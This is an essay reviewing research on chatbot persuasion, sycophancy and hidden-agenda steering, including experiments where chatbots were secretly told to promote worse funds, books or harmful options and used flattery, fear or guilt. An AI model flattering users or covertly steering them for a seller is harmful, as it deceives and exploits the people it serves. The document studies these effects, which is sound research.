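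Defenders of nudges reply that surgeons and cafeteria managers, like a chatbot listing laptops, can't avoid influencing people, so it seems odd to object when they choose how to do it deliberately and well. In the encyclopedia entry, Noggle answers with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so packed that everyone bumps into everyone else. Jones uses the crush to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the push.

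The story shows that an influence isn't acceptable just because some influence was unavoidable. It doesn't show that the salad is objectionable, because Jones harms his rival while the manager is trying to help her customers. The comparison with Jones is closer when a seller uses the unavoidable influence for its own benefit.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" in 2017 for personalised, continually updated nudging based on large amounts of data. A cafeteria displays its food the same way for everyone, but a recommender system can arrange its options differently for each customer, record what the customer chooses and rearrange them for the next visit. Susser and colleagues think most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend are transparent and helpful. They worry much more about hypernudges, which are harder to resist because they are hidden and aimed at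 one person's weaknesses.

The unavoidability reply covers only part of what a chatbot does, such as naming one bike first, because the chatbot also writes the arguments. It doesn't have to bring up the man's hard year or give the cheaper bike only one line. It could describe both bikes in similar detail, vary which comes first from one customer to the next, and tell him about the margin. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot could have related all five books to the reader's tastes, but it did this much more often for the sponsored one. The more freedom a chatbot has over what to say, the less of its influence can be excused as unavoidable.

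Adapting an argument to the listener can still be proper. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm in personalisation itself, and they count it as part of good persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break. But personalisation also makes manipulation more effective, as when a chatbot frightens someone prone to anxiety. Whether personalisation is proper depends on whether the chatbot adapts to the user's reasons or to his weak points. The bike buyer's bad knee is a reason to prefer one bike, but his low mood only makes him easier to sell to.

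Personalised conversation also makes Bovens's demand harder to meet. Anyone can walk into a cafeteria and look at the counter, and regular customers may notice when it changes. But the bike buyer sees only his own conversation, so he can't tell what the chatbot would have recommended if he hadn't mentioned his year.

### When the person wronged has no complaint

If the man likes his bike and has no complaint, it is hard to show that the retailer wronged him, because he may have wanted the more expensive one all along. Susser and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In their view, an attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation only if it affects the person's decision, just as a lie deceives only if someone believes it. To prove manipulation, an investigator would need to know what the retailer intended and what went on in the buyer's mind.

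Klenk thinks this part of their account also puts responsibility in the wrong place. Suppose a car salesman urges a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. On their account, the salesman has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through this, so whether manipulation occurred depends on how alert the buyer was. Klenk fears that governments would respond by training the public to be more alert instead of restraining sellers.

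The best reply to both problems is to judge the practice instead of the individual case. Susser and colleagues call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. An investigator can ask whether the seller tried to hide its influence, whether it meant to exploit people's weaknesses, and how closely it targeted them. The answers don't depend on whether the attempt worked on a particular customer or whether that customer minded. Police stop drunk drivers for a similar reason, even though some would have got home safely.

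This approach may suit chatbots better than human sales staff. The retailer's instruction to its chatbot is written down, and the company can record every conversation, whereas a salesman's reasons for praising a bike may exist only in his head. Investigators can also rerun a chatbot conversation without the instruction and compare the answers, which they can't do with a salesman.

But judging practices can show that the retailer behaved badly without showing that it wronged this buyer, which would matter if he wanted compensation. A supporter of the endorsement test could also agree to ban hidden, targeted sales tactics because they often lead to regret. The two views disagree about a practice that reliably leaves people content even after they learn about it. Susser and colleagues would still object to it, but the example of the woman with the martinis gives them less support here, because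 their case relies on how she would feel if she found out.

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is a distinct wrong. The encyclopedia entry describes Sarah Buss's argument that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship involves much of it. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. These arguments narrow the view more than they defeat it. Someone who enjoys a lover's charm hasn't agreed to the same treatment from a shop that presents its chatbot as an adviser. And on Gibert's view, the retailer could still have wronged the bike buyer, even if he rides the bike every day, provided that he had a right not to be misled about whose interests the chatbot served.

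## The view that chatbot advice mostly informs people

Someone could judge chatbots' influence by the endorsement test or by the objection to manipulation and still think that ordinary chatbots rarely fall short of either standard, because conversations change people's minds mostly by informing them. On this view, the man choosing between exercise bikes learns what the classes cost and which bike suits a bad knee, and then decides for himself. The chatbot may also flatter him, but he knows from experience not to take flattery at face value.

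The best evidence for this view comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They studied whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

### Thirty decisions and a flattering adviser

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty. Participants might split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or choose how many tedious counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. Most of the decisions could affect their pay. The set came from earlier research by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick decisions that suited a particular conclusion.

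Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions straight away and others after about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. A prewritten opening message told the chatbot which way they leaned, so it could easily agree with them.

Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the various choices and used another language model to record which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the choice the participant was leaning toward. The chatbot was also more agreeable than challenging, and more flattering than critical, in all thirty decisions.

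Yet the chats brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). After a chat, the gap was about a fifth smaller (0.22 standard deviations).

One participant's conversation shows how this could happen. The participant was leaning towards taking many counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this would pay more, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. It calculated that twenty jobs would pay $5 for 20 to 40 minutes of counting, and the participant settled on ten jobs.

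Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The experts were asked to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic, which may have encouraged that answer.

The figure of 0.22 may be somewhat too high. Three of the decisions offered only two options, and anything that makes such choices less predictable tends to narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann instead measured how sure people were of their choice in those three decisions, the overall narrowing fell to about 0.13 standard deviations, still clearly different from zero.

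A smaller gap is also not always an improvement, since a cautious retiree and a young worker with a steady salary probably should not invest the same amount. But seven of the decisions, such as estimating a tax bill, had a correct answer, and on those the chats reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. On the other 23, people chose more alike and felt surer of their choices, but there is no way to tell whether they chose better.

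### How to learn from a flatterer

People can learn from a biased adviser if they know roughly how biased the adviser is. A shopper whose friend calls almost every dress "lovely" learns little from that word but a lot from "fine". Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple mathematical model to show that this kind of adjustment for bias could explain their results.

Suppose Nora and Sam each have $1,000 to divide between savings and a stock fund. Nora is inclined to put $800 in the fund, and Sam $200. The chatbot estimates that $500 is best for both, but it shifts its advice $100 towards what each user already favours, so it recommends $600 to Nora and $400 to Sam. Both know that chatbots shift their advice by about $100, so Nora subtracts $100, Sam adds $100, and each arrives at $500. If they then average this with the amount they first had in mind, Nora invests $650 and Sam $350. The gap between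 them falls from $600 to $300, even though the chatbot shifted its advice towards what each already favoured.

The result depends on how much flattery they expect:

| Flattery added | Flattery expected | Nora and Sam hear | They correct this to | They invest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $500 and $500 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $300 | $300 | $800 and $200 | $500 and $500 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
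| $100 | $0 | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $900 and $100 | $800 and $200 | $800 and $200 | $600 |

In general, let *g* be the gap before the advice, *f* the flattery the chatbot adds, *e* the flattery users expect, and *w* the weight they give to the corrected advice. Then:

Change in the gap = *w* × [2(*f* − *e*) − *g*]

The gap widens only if the flattery exceeds what users expect by more than half the original gap. For Nora and Sam, that means more than $300 of unexpected flattery. In this model, even a lot of flattery does no harm if users can predict it, but users who are unsure how much to subtract will give the advice less weight.

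This explanation fits well with the finding that the chats narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among people who used it less. Regular users may have learned how much chatbots flatter. But they also rated the conversations as more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would also narrow the gap.

The correction works only if the chatbot's answer depends on the evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe how even a perfectly logical user can go wrong if it doesn't. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner is losing interest. She pastes in their messages, and the chatbot picks out three that sound distant. If she considers each message twice as likely to come from a partner who is losing interest as from one who isn't,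 her odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. But a chatbot that looks only for messages that fit her suspicion could have found three in almost any relationship, so she has learned nothing and should still put the chance at 50%.

It therefore matters whether chatbots only slant their answers to please users or choose all their evidence that way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 38% of the considerations went against the user's leaning, so people still had something to learn from. People moved less from their first leaning when the chatbot raised a larger share of points supporting it, and more when the chatbot stated more facts. Longer chats made no apparent difference, which suggests that the content mattered more than extra time to think. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not control what came up in each conversation.

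### What happened when the chatbot flattered more

Conlon and Schwardmann did control how sycophantic the chatbot was overall. In about half of the chats, they instructed it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. With this instruction, the share of considerations supporting the participant's leaning rose from 62% to 77%. One participant, leaning towards only a few counting jobs, complained that the work seemed tedious. The chatbot said this made total sense, mentioned burnout and advised trusting that instinct, and the participant took four jobs.

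With this chatbot, the narrowing disappeared, and people with opposite leanings ended up about as far apart as they would have been with no chatbot. This result rules out the reassuring idea that obvious flattery makes people suspicious and so drives them away from their first leaning. It also shows that people do not fully discount flattery, at least when there is more of it than they are used to.

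The extra flattery did not push choices further apart, but it made people with opposite leanings surer that their own side was right, widening the gap in confidence by 0.12 standard deviations. On decisions with no correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot also raised people's certainty about their choice more than the ordinary one did, although it gave them fewer facts. Feeling surer after a chat is therefore weak evidence of having learned something.

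### Whether users and companies want more flattery

Participants in this experiment rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. If people preferred the most flattering chatbot, companies would have a reason to supply it, and today's results would soon be out of date.

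Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. They found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. The comparison covers only the first reply, so it would miss a model that gives in later. In Anthropic's count of Claude conversations, sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back.

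Whether users would accept less flattery than they get now is a separate question. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. Two versions were told to flatter, one was told to put accuracy before agreement, and one had no special instructions. Participants did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. But they rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary one, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy.

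In separate tests where a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accurate version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or a colder tone. Either way, a company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to add flattery but some reason to keep any flattery its chatbot already has.

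Companies might also have a reason to make chatbots flatter users even if nobody enjoys it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company whose chatbot is less reliable on some subject, say tax, than its advertising suggests. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best to make the chatbot's answers bolder than its evidence justifies, because a well-informed adviser has reason to depart further from what the user already thinks. But people may check mainly the answers that surprise them. Answers close to the user's own view are then less likely to be checked, and if the difference in checking is large enough, the company does best to shade some answers towards that view. The argument is purely theoretical, but asking users what they like would not reveal the incentive it describes.

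### Chatbots and deliberative polls

Tasks involving money or counting are very different from politics, where people may hold their opinions more firmly. Researchers who study political opinions also have to deal with disagreement about which changes of mind are improvements. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) avoid this problem by comparing chatbots with a process that many people consider fair.

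In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. The organisers then survey the same citizens again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. If chatbots change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do, that is some reason to think they are informing people.

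Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting rules, taxes, energy and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six leading models, without instructing the models to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chats. Changes of opinion did not follow this pattern in a comparison group that talked with the same models about travel, so discussing the issues seems to have caused it.

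Deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on these proposals, by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, but the chats did not. The overall spread of opinion had fallen in the polls but rose slightly after the chats, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot is less likely than a political opponent to tell people they are wrong, but they did not test this.

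An average change of opinion is also a poor way to detect flattery. If a chatbot makes supporters of a tax more supportive and opponents more opposed, the two effects can cancel out. The link with the polls did hold among people who started with similar opinions, which makes the link harder to dismiss. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that two processes can move opinions in the same direction for different reasons.

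### Facts persuade, including false ones

If chatbots persuaded best through flattery or knowledge of a person's weaknesses, the view that they mostly inform people would be harder to defend. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). They instructed 19 models to use a range of strategies to argue for positions on 707 political issues.

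The most effective strategy was to give people facts and evidence. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to provide information shifted them by 10.6. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing on the listener's experiences), did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between the set-ups they tried.

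Personalisation added little. Giving a model information about the listener, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, raised its effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1 point. This should somewhat reassure people who fear that chatbots will exploit individual weaknesses. But every model could already respond to what people said in the conversation, so the experiments measured only the effect of adding more information. They also tested only political opinions, and knowing that someone is in a low mood may help more with selling them an exercise bike than with defending a tax policy.

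The evidence so far suggests that people changed their minds because they heard reasons, but some of those reasons were false. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly by machine, and tested the method against professional fact-checkers. The researchers rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would shift opinions by about 16 points, in conversations with about 22 claims each, of which 30% would be inaccurate.

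The false claims were probably a by-product and not the reason the chatbots persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This suggests that an accurate chatbot could be just as persuasive. But someone who changes their mind after hearing 22 claims in a few minutes can't check most of them. They may be responding to reasons, as this view holds, and still end up misinformed.

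### What the view concedes

Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more to confirm people's choices where identity is at stake than it did in their experiment, and they mention the contrary results of Cheng, Lee and colleagues on quarrels. Their experiment did not test decisions such as whether to leave a partner, and a participant who took on too many counting jobs lost about 40 minutes at most.

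An average over thirty decisions can also hide an exception. Choices moved closer together in 25 of the thirty, and the evidence for this was at least moderately strong in ten. Only one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, had similar evidence of choices moving apart. Chance could easily produce one such result among thirty, but this was also the decision most like ordinary shopping. Averages can hide differences between people too. If a chatbot saves 99 customers $10 each and persuades another to quit a job he can't replace, the average customer could be worse off even though 99 gained. If the job paid little enough, the average could show a gain even though he was ruined.

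The experiment also tested a chatbot with nothing to sell. Suppose the company that runs the stock fund secretly instructs the chatbot to add $200 to every recommendation. Nora now hears $800 and Sam hears $600. They know about the usual $100 of flattery, so they correct for it and both arrive at $700. Nora invests $750 and Sam invests $450, each $100 more than without the instruction. The gap between them is still $300, as it was with the honest estimate, so a researcher who measured only the gap would miss the increase. Nora and Sam could correct for the extra $200 as easily as they correct for the flattery, but only if someone told them about it.

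## How far a chatbot can move a choice

If a bank secretly instructs its chatbot to recommend the more expensive of two funds, a researcher measuring the harm has to know which customers chose badly. That is often a matter of opinion. A man who buys a $1,500 exercise bike instead of a $500 one may have good reasons. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering people two funds that tracked the same market and differed only in their fees. Once a person had decided how much to invest, one of the funds was certain to pay out less. Economists call such a fund a dominated option, meaning one that leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative whatever happens.

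### Two funds and a known mistake

Invented fees show how this works. Fund A takes 1 unit from every payment and 4% of the final value. Fund B takes 2 units from every payment and 2% of the final value. A customer who pays 40 a month into fund A has 39 invested each time and keeps 96% of what it becomes, so each payment is worth 37.44 before any growth. In fund B it is worth 38 × 0.98, or 37.24. If she pays in 80 a month, the figures are 75.84 for A and 76.44 for B. Whatever the market does next, it multiplies both funds by the same amount. After six months she would have:

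| Monthly payment | What the market does to her money | Fund A pays | Fund B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Halves it | 112.32 | 111.72 |
| 40 | Leaves it unchanged | 224.64 | 223.44 |
| 40 | Doubles it | 449.28 | 446.88 |
| 80 | Halves it | 227.52 | 229.32 |
| 80 | Leaves it unchanged | 455.04 | 458.64 |
| 80 | Doubles it | 910.08 | 917.28 |

In general, let *x* be the monthly payment, *b* the fee on each purchase, *a* the share taken at the end, and *G* what one unit paid in every month would have grown to without fees. Then:

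Payout = (*x* − *b*) × (1 − *a*) × *G*

Since *G* is the same for both funds, they pay the same amount when (*x* − 1) × 0.96 = (*x* − 2) × 0.98, which gives a payment of *x* = 50. Fund A is better for smaller payments and fund B for larger ones.

Cautious and risk-taking customers who pay in the same amount should therefore pick the same fund, because no hope or fear about the market would be a reason to pick the other one. Judging their choice also doesn't require asking whether they are happy with it.

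In the experiment, participants received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six rounds. They decided how much to invest in a fund before they saw the exact fees. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%, so the first was better for investments below about 67 units and the second for larger ones. Some participants then talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which had the fees and the amount they were investing. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, but suggested no tactics and did not tell participants about the instruction. In a separate check with no fund to promote, the model found the better one 99% of the time, so its bad advice came from the instruction and not from poor arithmetic.

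Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. When the chatbot promoted that fund, the share was 23.6 percentage points higher, at 87%. When it promoted the worse fund, the share was 29.3 points lower than without advice, at 34%, which is below the 50% expected from random choice.

The averages combine two very different groups. Among people who had invested at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly on their own, but only 48% did so after talking to a chatbot that promoted the worse fund. These investors scored higher on financial literacy, though they may also have simply chosen the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. For people who had invested less, the fund with the lower percentage fee was the wrong choice. Only 28% of them chose correctly without advice, and a chatbot promoting the better fund raised that to 74%.

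A chatbot could recommend the worse fund without saying anything false. For example, with the invented fees, it could tell the customer paying in 80 a month that fund A costs half as much per purchase. Investors who had received bad advice were only slightly less satisfied with it than those who had received good advice, averaging 3.75 out of 5 against 4.08.

The loss can be larger when someone also tampers with the chatbot's evidence. In *The Illusion of Choice* (2026), people made decisions with known right answers, using a chatbot that looked up documents for them. The researchers corrupted some of the documents and told the chatbot to present its findings misleadingly. Accuracy fell by up to 50 points when people made the decisions themselves, and by up to 28 points when AI agents made the decisions for them.

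### Paid advisers, debaters and fundraisers

Salespeople have always steered customers, so Greubel and colleagues also recruited human advisers. Each of 600 ordinary participants would earn £2.50 if the investor they advised picked a particular fund. In another 200 pairs, the advisers said they worked in financial advice. In another version of the experiment, the chatbot belonged to the investor's "bank", played by another participant who could earn the same £2.50. All these investors knew that someone's bonus depended on their choice.

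| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Chatbot with a disclosed bank interest | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| Paid lay adviser | 80% | 49% | 31 |
| Paid professional adviser | 82% | 38% | 44 |

The last column measures how much the adviser's instructions affected the outcome. The chatbots clearly had more influence than the lay advisers, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. Their lead over the professionals is less certain because few professionals took part, and when both groups promoted the worse fund, the difference could easily be due to chance.

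Greubel and colleagues expected disclosure of the bank's financial interest to make investors more sceptical, but it made no measurable difference. The disclosure did not specify how much the bank would earn or from which fund. A suspicious investor could still have guessed that the bank preferred whatever its chatbot recommended, but few seem to have acted on that.

Two-option quizzes give similar results. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers to questions about trivia, visual illusions and future events. A partner argued for one of the two answers, which was wrong about half the time. Human partners earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose correctly 89% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, argued for the right answer and 54% when it argued for the wrong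 one. With human partners, the figures were 85% and 65%. The researchers had warned quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, while the human partners' influence did not.

Expert persuaders also lose to AI in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Later, 43 of the debaters trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The extra training narrowed the gap but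 did not close it.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the trained debaters. This suggests that its advantage came mainly from how much information it could deliver, not from special insight into people.

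In the fund experiment, the chatbot wrote more than the human advisers, but neither that nor its choice of arguments explained much of its lead. Extra facts may have added little because there were only two fees to discuss. Greubel and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it who had given the advice. The chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7, and the ratings accounted for most of the difference in success. GPT-5 mini was partly rating its own writing, but a rival company's model gave similar results, and high ratings also predicted success for human advisers. The ratings don't explain why some conversations were more persuasive than others.

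In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The canvassers had to work by text message, which may not be how they work best.

### Finance, politics and health

Chatbots are well suited to steering a choice between funds, because the subject is technical and the answer depends on a calculation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether steering works equally well on other subjects. In nine experiments in Britain, the United States and India, participants considered an investment, a public policy or a food supplement. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided a hypothetical sum (1,000 dollars in the United States) between a steady fund and a risky one, learned more about both, and then divided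 it again.

About a third of the participants learned more by turning over cards with short arguments on them. The others talked to the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model not to deceive anyone or make anything up (non-explicit steering). In the other half, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt (explicit steering). The cards were also one-sided, so the results compare the conversations with slanted reading, not with no influence at all.

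The researchers counted people as changing sides if they started out against the option promoted to them and ended up for it. Those who already leaned towards it, or were neutral, counted as more committed if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The participant counts give these shares:

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
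|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became more committed | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Put up some of their bonus | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, where it also got more people to risk some of a small bonus on their investment plan. In public policy it changed many opinions, but the rise in donations to a campaign group was small enough to be due to chance. In health it did not noticeably affect how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

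In one health result, the pattern reversed, and people who already leaned towards a supplement were less likely to become more committed after talking to the non-explicitly steered model than after reading the cards. This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the product ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. The model may also have been less persuasive on health. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health than about the other subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

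The cards complicate comparisons between topics. They made only 17% of people more committed in finance, compared with 58% in health, so the model had much more room to outperform them in finance. The results therefore don't show that people are three or four times easier to steer about money than about medicine.

Indian participants' results also differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indians were less likely to become more committed to an opinion but more willing to act, for example by signing a petition or giving money. Most tests of chatbot persuasion have used British or American participants, so their results may not apply well to other countries.

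### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including false urgency, social pressure and attempts to make people doubt their own judgement. It flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet both kinds of steering changed opinions about equally often, and equal shares of people donated.

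Some of the cues may have made the model less persuasive. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed a group of outsiders or cast doubt on sources such as the news. If these effects partly cancel out, the total number of cues won't predict much. These were correlations, though, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

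Much of what persuades people also falls outside the eight cues. A model uses none of the cues when it gives three good arguments for a policy and leaves out the arguments against it. Both versions of the model argued for one side throughout, and that may explain most of their effect.

The count is also rough. The model that did the counting agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so their results leave open whether manipulation works in other subjects. In health, the instruction to manipulate did seem to help, as explicit steering got 55% of opponents to change sides, compared with 41% for non-explicit steering.

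### Hidden agendas in shopping and personal life

Researchers had found similar effects with older models. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes a January 2024 experiment that asked 528 people in Britain to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Before choosing, participants spent up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant running on GPT-4, which had instructions to favour one of the books subtly and not to lie.

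The assistant was good at using people's tastes to promote the book it had been given. One reader said they liked fantasy and crime novels, which suggested *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, but the assistant was supposed to promote *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic love story. It conceded the point about fantasy and asked whether it wasn't exciting to try something outside one's usual genres. When the reader agreed, it recommended *Norwegian Wood* as the choice for someone with an "adventurous spirit".

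Reversing the assistant's instructions would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The comparable figure for the chatbot, in the last column of the table of fund advisers, is 53. The models and tasks were very different, so the lower figure does not mean that people are harder to steer about novels. Werner and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant, so they could not tell how many people's choices each version had changed.

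Despite the study's title, 61% of participants correctly answered that the assistant had tried to influence them. The instructions had mentioned a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, which probably made participants more alert than ordinary shoppers. But those who noticed still tended to choose the book the assistant promoted. The effect was somewhat stronger among those who had not noticed, although the evidence for that difference was weak.

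Either novel would have been a reasonable purchase. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave their chatbots harmful goals instead. Each of their 233 participants considered three situations, either about shopping or personal troubles such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three bad ones. A shopper might see a suitable fitness tracker, one that probably didn't exist, one over budget and one with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

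The study compared three chatbots. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden goal and a scoring system that awarded it 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. In the personal situations, participants switched to a bad option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% with the neutral one. In the shopping situations, they switched in about 60% of cases with the manipulative chatbots, compared with either 28% or 36% with the neutral one, as the study's abstract and results section give different figures.

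The manipulative chatbots increased moves to bad options by roughly 30 points over the neutral chatbot in both the shopping and the emotional situations. Even with the neutral chatbot, which wasn't trying to mislead anyone, people moved to bad options more often in the shopping situations. These results cast doubt on Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that people are more susceptible about money than about emotions.

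The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched to a bad option. Giving the chatbot a hidden goal was enough to sway them, much as it had been in the policy conversations at Google DeepMind, so a company would not need to know any psychology to steer its customers.

In the personal situations, fewer than 10% of participants who had talked to a manipulative chatbot mentioned signs of a hidden motive, and about 80% said it had been helpful. But the researchers had to decide which options were bad in these situations. They classed venting without solving the problem as harmful, a judgment that is usually sensible but less certain than the fees of the two funds. For example, someone who wants to complain to a sister about a tactless friend may have chosen well.

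### What pennies and invented products leave untested

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. Under the fund experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, out of about £4.50 in total earnings. Werner and colleagues' readers did not have to buy the novel they chose, and Sabour and colleagues' participants chose for an imaginary person. The donations to Save the Children were real, but giving to charity is not normally a mistake.

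People might be harder to steer when more is at stake. Someone about to invest her savings has a reason to redo the calculation or ask a friend. But larger decisions are often more confusing, and confused people may rely more on an adviser. The investors who had the most trouble with the fund task gained the most from good advice, so people may be easier to help, and to mislead, when a decision is difficult. Experiments can't easily settle this, because researchers aren't allowed to trick people into losing their savings.

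Testing chatbots with invented products removes many of shoppers' usual defences. Participants can't ask a relative who has used a fictitious supplement or read a newspaper review of it. Akbulut and colleagues also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, and Liu and colleagues barred theirs from searching the web. These rules made the comparisons more reliable, but they also blocked the most obvious way to catch a misleading adviser. In these respects, the experiments probably overstate how far a shop's chatbot could sway customers.

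In other respects, the experiments may understate the effect. Participants had no history with the chatbot and usually talked to it for a few minutes about something that mattered little to them. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with physical or mental health conditions, for good ethical reasons, but some of those people might have been easier to manipulate. The man tempted by the exercise bike, by contrast, has had a hard year and may have been telling the same chatbot about it for months.

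The researchers also recorded choices immediately after the conversation, while many real decisions leave time for second thoughts. A customer who likes a bike on Monday may lose interest by Tuesday. She can also return a bike after buying it, but participants could not return a fund.

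## Whether people stand by choices a chatbot steered them towards

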